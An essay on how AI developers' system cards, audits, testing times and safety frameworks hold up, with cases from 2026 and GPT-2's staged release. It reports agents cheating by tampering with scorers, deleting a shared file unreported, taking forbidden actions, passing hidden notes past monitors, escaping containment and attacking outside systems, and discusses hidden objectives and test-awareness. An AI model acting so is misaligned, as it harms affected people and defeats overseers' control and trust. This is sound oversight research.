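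Each of these failures needs a different remedy. A developer can quickly fix ambiguous wording by saying what it measured when it calls a model "more aligned". Describing the test fully takes a few more pages. But if the test needs a model without safeguards, the public cannot repeat it, however fully the developer describes it. Chaudhury calls his audit a proof of concept, and the 21% covers claims about performance and reliability as well as safety.

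### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The audits so far mostly concern missing information. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, is more about emphasis. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because Anthropic had used internal software, its own scoring methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't select. Simula also found that Anthropic had played down bad news by reporting it in the card "beneath a reassuring headline". Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 and found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains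 as working against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model had also become worse at resisting prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for the model to read) and at handling conversations about self-harm.

How bad "seven times" is depends on the starting rate. Rises from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks and from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but the second would make the model useless for safety research. Still, a reader who looked only at the summary would have missed that an outside body had found a decline.

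Simula also criticised a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to the user. There may be good reasons for the safeguard, but it makes outside checks harder. A researcher who gets a poor score when testing the public model may not know whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard lowered its performance.

Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with others and about contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar declines in safety, and Simula treats the problem as industry-wide.

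### Unverifiable claims and false ones

A claim that nobody outside the company can check may still be true, so Chaudhury's figures don't mean that 79% of the claims were false, or even doubtful. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce it or if it goes beyond what its evidence can support. They stress that a fragile claim may be true and useful. The danger is that people will rely on it more than the evidence warrants.

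The cases so far show that a card can mislead a reader in several ways, most of which don't involve a false statement:

| Problem | Example | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The figure is wrong | Health scores for GPT-6 Astra from a misconfigured test, which OpenAI later corrected | Running the test again |
| The figure is right but invites a wrong conclusion | o3 and o1 both scoring 59% in virology | Using the harder version, or explaining the limits of the easier one |
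| The bad news is there but hard to notice | The declines in safety that Simula found in the Mythos 5 card | Putting them in the summary |
| Nobody outside can tell | Opus 4's private test of 33 questions | An example question, or an auditor who can see them all |

Developers have good reasons for withholding some of this. A published test question can end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they were trained on the answer. Detailed results on biological weapons might help someone build one. The companies also have trade secrets, and they sometimes test under great time pressure. Brundage has criticised the companies for assessing their own work, but he and his co-authors agree that many details are "legitimately confidential".

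These reasons justify keeping most questions private, but not much else. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a single example, with the dangerous parts blacked out, and keep the rest secret. OpenAI has published examples like this. Secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving out how many times a developer ran a test, how well human experts did, or what score would have changed its conclusion, because these details give nothing away to terrorists or competitors.

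### How the claims compare with outside tests

Outsiders can test a released model themselves instead of relying on the card. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. One agent, asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

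| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

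These results broadly agree with OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. The model had not cheated in OpenAI's hacking test. Gray Swan did not check that result, because it tested a later version on different tasks, but a company that had invented its progress would be unlikely to come first in somebody else's test. Small differences in the table mean little, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

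A model can do well on one safety test and badly on another. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injections but cheated more than OpenAI's. A buyer therefore learns very little from a phrase like "our safest model" until the company says which danger it means.

Low rates can also add up over repeated attempts. Gray Swan found that single attempts to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra broke through its safeguards 2.9% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.971⁵⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the user long before the fiftieth. Breaking through a safeguard is also much easier than making a weapon. Whether safeguards are "sufficient" depends on how these factors combine, so the rate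 for one attempt isn't enough to decide it.

In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure how much it would cost to break their safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. This is good evidence for OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about their safeguards at the time. The companies' own cards can't provide this kind of comparison, since each company tests in its own way.

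Outside tests have been less favorable on other points. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which had rules against certain actions. All five models it examined tried to cheat without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took those actions anyway. The institute used another AI model to search the test records for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases.

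Gray Swan has its own interests because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps its test questions secret, for the same reason the developers do, so nobody else can rerun the tests exactly. Its results are more credible than a developer's mainly because it has less to gain from any particular model doing well and because it puts every model through the same test.

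### Scorecards for companies

Two indexes try to sum up a company's practices in a grade or a score. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded preparations for existential risk most harshly, giving no company more than a D+.

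The experts relied on public material and a voluntary company survey, which favors companies that publish a lot. Information sharing is also one of the six graded areas, and Anthropic got a B+ in it. The company's overall grade combines that with its D+ for existential safety, although publishing a lot does not make a dangerous model safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs.

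The graders are also not neutral about AI. The institute published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Stuart Russell signed it, and Sneha Revanur runs the campaign group Encode. Their judgements may well be right, but someone who thinks existential risk is unlikely would weight the six areas differently and might rank the developers differently.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), the latest edition from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures only openness. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Companies scored lower than before, but the researchers had also made several indicators stricter and added four companies they had never scored, including DeepSeek and xAI. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company disclosed less.

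Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the companies, including OpenAI and Google, wrote their own transparency reports for the index, while the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. A company that writes its own report can point to information that an outsider might overlook. The index covers models from early to mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, so the scores are of little use to anyone choosing a model now. The scores also measure openness rather than safety, so a company that described a reckless test programme in full could still score well.

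### What behavioural tests can't establish

Almost all the evidence in a system card is behavioural, meaning that testers give the model a task and see what it does. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this evidence can't support some of the claims governments now want, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, however well the test is documented.

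An example with invented figures, using the odds rule from the discussion of costly warnings, shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful objective, so the odds that it is harmless are 9 to 1. A harmless model passes the test 95% of the time. If a harmful one would pass only 19% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 95/19, or 5, and the chance of a hidden objective falls to about 2%. But if the harmful model recognises the test and also passes 95% of the time, the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many times the same kind of test is repeated.

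Behavioural tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that writes a working cyberattack clearly has the ability, but if it fails, the testers might not have found the right way to ask. The evidence for the two halves of Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 is therefore unequal. High scores are good evidence that a model may have passed the lower threshold, whereas low ratings are weaker evidence that it is below the higher one.

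"Cannot" is too strong for models that are bad at hiding things. The models in the British tests broke rules but left a record of their reasoning, and every such failure is informative. Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to the most serious risks and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for more modest claims. Their conclusion will matter more if models get better at recognising tests.

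OpenAI has found that safety tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in practice. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but models did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a false one.

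So some models may be failing because they misunderstand what the testers want, and a bad score in a card may exaggerate the danger. But if a model's score depends on its guess about the purpose of the test, a model that guesses well could look safer than it is. OpenAI says it has begun tracking the gap, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, explains where each of the company's methods falls short.

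Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to look inside the model as well. One technique is the linear probe, a simple statistical tool for detecting a pattern, such as deception, in the numbers a model computes. In one study they cite, probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But deception may be rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe checking a million answers would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, and somebody would have to sort through them. Probes also require access to the inside of the model, which independent evaluators seldom have, and Seth and Sankarapu admit that such methods aren't yet mature enough to settle the matter alone.

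### What auditors could add

An auditor with access to confidential material could answer many of the questions that a card leaves open, and could do so without publishing the answers. Financial auditors already work this way. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the best of current practice in AI, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine one system. At the second, they see more private information and look at the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say that the third and fourth aren't feasible yet.

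They also want auditors to choose their own tests instead of just confirming the company's, and to put conditions on how long their conclusions stay valid, since a model's safeguards can change within days of an audit. Letting auditors choose the tests matters most, because a company that chooses them can get a favourable result even from an honest auditor.

In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups. A team of six from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. It will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can make them do it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The training records are especially useful because they don't depend on how a model behaves when it detects that it is being observed. METR will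 study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

The publication terms are better than a simple promise of independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, so readers will at least know where information is missing.

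Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement still falls short of what Sam Altman promised in September. Altman pledged that evaluators would have the same access as employees, but these groups get the access OpenAI agrees each assessment needs. Mowshowitz still welcomes the scheme because OpenAI adopted it voluntarily. He thinks the work of the fourth group, Goodfire, looks more like contract work than an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

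### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders were involved. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

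The act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

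This rule covers much less of the problem than it might seem to. A misconfigured test is an honest mistake, so the exception probably applies. Playing down bad results could count as misleading, but a company could defend itself by showing that it printed them somewhere in a 200-page card. Worse results on self-harm also have little to do with catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The rule also gives companies a reason to be vague, because "fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed" is easier to disprove than "our safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk". Chaudhury's audit suggests that ambiguous wording is already common.

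Somebody also has to be able to tell when a statement is false. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this point about training data disclosures, which existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate. Safety tests are at least as technical. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, which may help investigators, but it doesn't require independent audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required them, but the governor vetoed it.

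Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and agreements, including the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act, and looked closely at seven. Under all seven, independent evaluators lacked the access they needed to check everything developers were supposed to show. A company can satisfy such a law with its own documents, even if nobody else can verify them.

The United States may soon go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. How much the auditors can add will depend on what the companies have to show them. If they saw only the public documents,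 they would face the same obstacles as Chaudhury.

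## Whether models are released before they are adequately tested

A system card can describe every test accurately even if the tests were too few or too rushed. No law says how long a developer must test a frontier model before releasing it, so critics who call a release premature may mean quite different things. Four yardsticks cover most of their complaints:

- whether testers had enough time
- whether people from outside the company could test the model before its release
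- whether they tested the version that customers got
- whether the safeguards behind the safety claim were working on release day

A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might give testers six months with a model but not finish its safeguards until the night before launch.

### Testing times

Competition gives developers a reason to hurry, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was cutting the time for safety tests from weeks or months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some of those testing o3 in 2025 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its process more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly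 for catastrophic risks.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault in any week. One tester working for 26 weeks would have about a 94% chance of finding it (1 − 0.9²⁶), and so would 26 testers working separately for one week. A company can therefore shorten its tests without weakening them if it runs more of them at once. This doesn't work for faults that a tester finds by building on someone else's earlier discovery, or for trials in which people need time to learn to use the model.

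There are no comparable figures for 2026, but the dates of some announcements give a rough idea of the time available for testing. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It released the model on 3 September, which left 27 days to confirm the result, strengthen the safeguards and test them. That is much longer than the week some testers had with o3 and much shorter than the six months for GPT-4. However, the 27 days cover only the time from the warning sign to the launch, and OpenAI may have run other tests on Astra before August.

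New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, and by 1 December Gray Swan was publishing results for Fable 5.2. A company that releases three versions in six months can't spend six months testing each one after training. It can reuse tests and safeguards from the previous version, which is sensible if the new one is only slightly more capable.

### Access for outside testers

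Outside testers still have uneven access to models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch, while OpenAI said in August that government agencies and safety groups would help to test Astra. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. That request would make it hard for OpenAI to argue later that such testing is unnecessary.

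An investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of how long outsiders need. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, to study the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they planned to spend two days on site but spent six. OpenAI invited them back twice, first after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and it gave them a fuller set. If they had left after two days, they would have had to base their conclusions on the incomplete data.

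The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say the cuts left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge worrying that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Evaluators who depend on an invitation will always have this worry, however much access the company grants.

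It was easier for these investigators to ask for four more days than it is for people testing a model before release, because extending an investigation is a small burden on a company, while extending the tests may delay a launch.

### The version tested and the safeguards

The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI said the earlier versions were "basically identical" to the final ones. That may be true, but a model can gain abilities in its last weeks of training, and only a test of the finished model can show whether it did. A developer could run a short set of its most sensitive tests on the final version and repeat the rest only if the scores have changed.

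Testers need a copy without safeguards to measure what a model can do, so testing a version other than the released one isn't always a fault. A careful developer tests the finished product as well. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that the published tests may also "have not been representative" of where companies actually use their models.

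The best evidence on safeguards is FAR.AI's July comparison, in which cheap attacks broke the safeguards of two released models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a developer's case for release depended on safeguards that anyone could break for the price of a cheap phone, it released the model too early. If the developer instead argued that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards, the result matters much less.

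### System cards that came late or never

A missing system card doesn't prove that a developer skipped its tests, but it leaves customers with no way of telling. The best-known cases date from 2025:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company regarded the launch as an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback. Within days, though, anyone could use the model free of charge.
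- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said in the meantime that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on how they labeled their models. A short delay might be justified for a limited experiment with a few hundred users, but calling a model experimental doesn't reduce the number of people who can misuse it. OpenAI had a better argument, because a model weaker than one it has already assessed probably adds little risk. It could have published that argument in two pages on the day of release.

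California's SB 53 has since made this kind of delay riskier by requiring a report from large developers with each new frontier model. The act defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer can't avoid the requirement by calling a model experimental. A model trained with less computing power can fall outside the rule even if it is very capable.

### Changes to the safety frameworks

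When a developer says that it tested a model under its safety framework, it is using a standard that it can rewrite. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how often developers revise their frameworks without telling readers. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one numbered or dated version, and Zhu compared the commitments in twelve pairs of successive versions from those seven. A change counted as material if it altered, for instance, what the company would test, what result would trigger action, or how firmly the company promised to act. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, mentioned each change.

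Companies had published an account of the revisions for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly announced 140 of these, referred vaguely to 134 and left out 118. They therefore left out 30% of the changes, or 64% if vague references count as omissions. The other four pairs all came from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Across all twelve pairs, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and 230 of them (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This percentage leaves out 173 commitments that the companies added. If those are included, those 230 changes make up just under half of the total.

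Some of the weakened commitments bear directly on testing:

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test releases | Outside testing is at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing |
| Anthropic | Full assessment after a fourfold gain in effective computing power, or six months of further training | Risk reports every three to six months | The new schedule, but not the loss of the old trigger |
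| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research illustrated by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate | No figure | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Meta | Won't release a model at "high" risk | May release it if safeguards bring the risk down | The change itself |
| xAI | Must score below 50% for dishonesty on a named test | A general standard of acceptable risk, without a figure | Nothing |

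OpenAI also added a footnote about models made by shrinking or adapting one that falls below its High threshold. These models would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The footnote affects which version of a model gets tested, but none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions it.

Companies mentioned weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but were less likely to announce the weakenings clearly. They failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If vague references count as announcements, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. Zhu doesn't infer that the companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may simply be keener on what they have added.

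The study has some weaknesses. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, and checked the results with several Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study. The models agreed closely on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on what counted as a clear announcement, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

A weaker commitment to testing doesn't prove that the testing itself is weaker. As the embedded assessments show, OpenAI gives outsiders more access now than it did when it dropped its commitment to provide it. But its framework no longer requires that access, so OpenAI could end the assessments next year without breaking the framework.

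### The break-ins during testing

In 2026, models being tested at several companies broke into outside computer systems. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Those that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

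*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some of the incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In others, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real companies' systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. Two of the companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged that its models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Google and Meta have also confirmed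 that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express and CNN reported.

These incidents are strong evidence that the companies were careless about testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off safeguards they use on their public products. Tests of this kind often require that, but a company that removes one layer of protection needs to strengthen the others. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing, and Gioino reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after it began.

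OpenAI then announced better controls, but another agent escaped on 20 September. The company's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, much faster than before, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to contain agents as they become more capable.

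The break-ins are weaker evidence about the safety of products that people can buy, because the test conditions differed from ordinary use, such as asking for help with a spreadsheet. Testers had told the models to hack something, removed safeguards and, at OpenAI, run thousands of agents at once.

The comparison is imperfect because some of the models involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, were also available to customers, so the incidents show what a released model may try to do if its safeguards fail. This makes the fourth yardstick more important for products that depend on safeguards.

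### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued it on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, that it ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted correspondence.

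OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

No court has yet tested these claims. If the state can prove them, they will support the charge that OpenAI overstated its safety, because it assured the public that its safeguards were strong while it had evidence that they couldn't contain its models. They will do less to show that it released products too early, because California's complaint contrasts OpenAI's public models, which had safeguards, with its experiments, which did not.

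The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law. Bonta wants a court order against the practices, the return of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted, for instance, every misled customer as a violation. But the court order could matter more than any penalty, since it might specify how OpenAI must run its tests.

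### Pauses, and doubts among staff

In August, OpenAI also halted any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, after finding that the model might be at the Critical level. Constantin thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after the July attack, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the attack and Astra's test results as signs of growing risk.

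The second pause, in September, went further in one respect. One of OpenAI's safety leads wrote that the company had stopped all use of its most capable models until it had hardened its systems. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and said it would start another with more measures to keep the model to its task. ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running, so the company lost research time but no immediate sales. A company interested only in speed would probably have fixed the fault and continued the same run. But both pauses followed an accident, so they are little evidence of how careful OpenAI is beforehand.

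In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. The companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, but have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some staff think the problem can be solved, while others want to stop training new models. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions spoke to Mills, apparently anonymously, so outsiders can't tell how many of them worked on safety or had tested the models themselves.

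The report shows that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding models they could sell, but also that some employees who know what a release would involve fear executives will put profits first. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed training a recent model. If either company releases one of the withheld models in the next few months, it should be able to explain which of its employees' objections it has answered, and how.

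### Models in use before release

All four yardsticks treat the public launch as the start of the risk, but the companies' own staff use a model long before that. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from a research version of Claude that the public couldn't use. Unreleased models also took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

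Chan told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought running them without safeguards against hacking might have contributed to some of the incidents, though he didn't name any. Chan is a critic with ties to the companies. He and his colleague Sam Manning worked with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders on a paper about AI that speeds up its own development.

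Keeping a model inside the company reduces some risks, since a terrorist can't ask it for help and the developer can switch it off. It does less to reduce the risk that the model itself will misbehave, because employees often let it act more freely, and with fewer safeguards, than customers could. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic told Mills. A rule requiring longer testing before release could even increase the risk if the model spent the extra months working inside the company under weak controls.

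Some of the people Mills interviewed would like companies to keep their most powerful models internal and sell limited products based on them for science, mathematics and business. This would protect the public from misuse, but outsiders would know even less about those models. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries aren't public.

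### Whether testing is getting shorter

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests between 2023 and 2025. The Financial Times had several sources, and OpenAI defended the shorter times instead of denying them. It is unclear whether the trend continued in 2026. New versions now follow one another quickly, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after a first alarming result. But both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed models, and the tests themselves may have become more efficient. There is stronger evidence for a different complaint, that in 2026 the companies tested models they could not reliably contain and several found out late what those models had done.

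Developers could settle much of the argument about speed by publishing a few dates for each model: when training finished, when each round of testing began and ended, and when employees started using the model. They could also report how many days outside testers had and which exact version produced each result. It would be even more useful to know how often testers asked for more time and whether they got it, but companies are unlikely to volunteer that.

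Information about incidents is missing too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's own researchers had only part of this access in August.

Even a simple incident rate is hard to work out. Anthropic's review found three cases in about 141,000 runs, or roughly one in 47,000. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 comes from California's complaint, with no published number of runs. OpenAI's count may be higher because the company was less careful, ran more tests or looked harder for incidents.

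## Two models called too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but kept it from the public. Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview seven years later. Headlines called both models too dangerous to release, though neither company's announcement used those words.

Some of the same people were involved in both decisions. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark put their names to the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. Someone who sees such warnings as a sales technique could say the two men used it twice, while someone who thinks they are sincere could say the men have been consistent for seven years. We need to look at what happened to the models afterwards to choose between these views.

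### GPT-2's release in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

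The post was fairly modest. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It said some researchers could already build an equivalent model, so it hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also described the model's mistakes, such as writing about fires burning under water, and said it took a few tries to get a good sample.

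Press coverage often left out these caveats, as The Verge did in its 2019 headline *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous*. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned in MIT Technology Review whether the fanfare was warranted. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider how people might misuse the models they released.

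In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public | Share of the full model's size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the full model. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2.

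When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had not found anyone doing it. It acknowledged it couldn't know about every threat.

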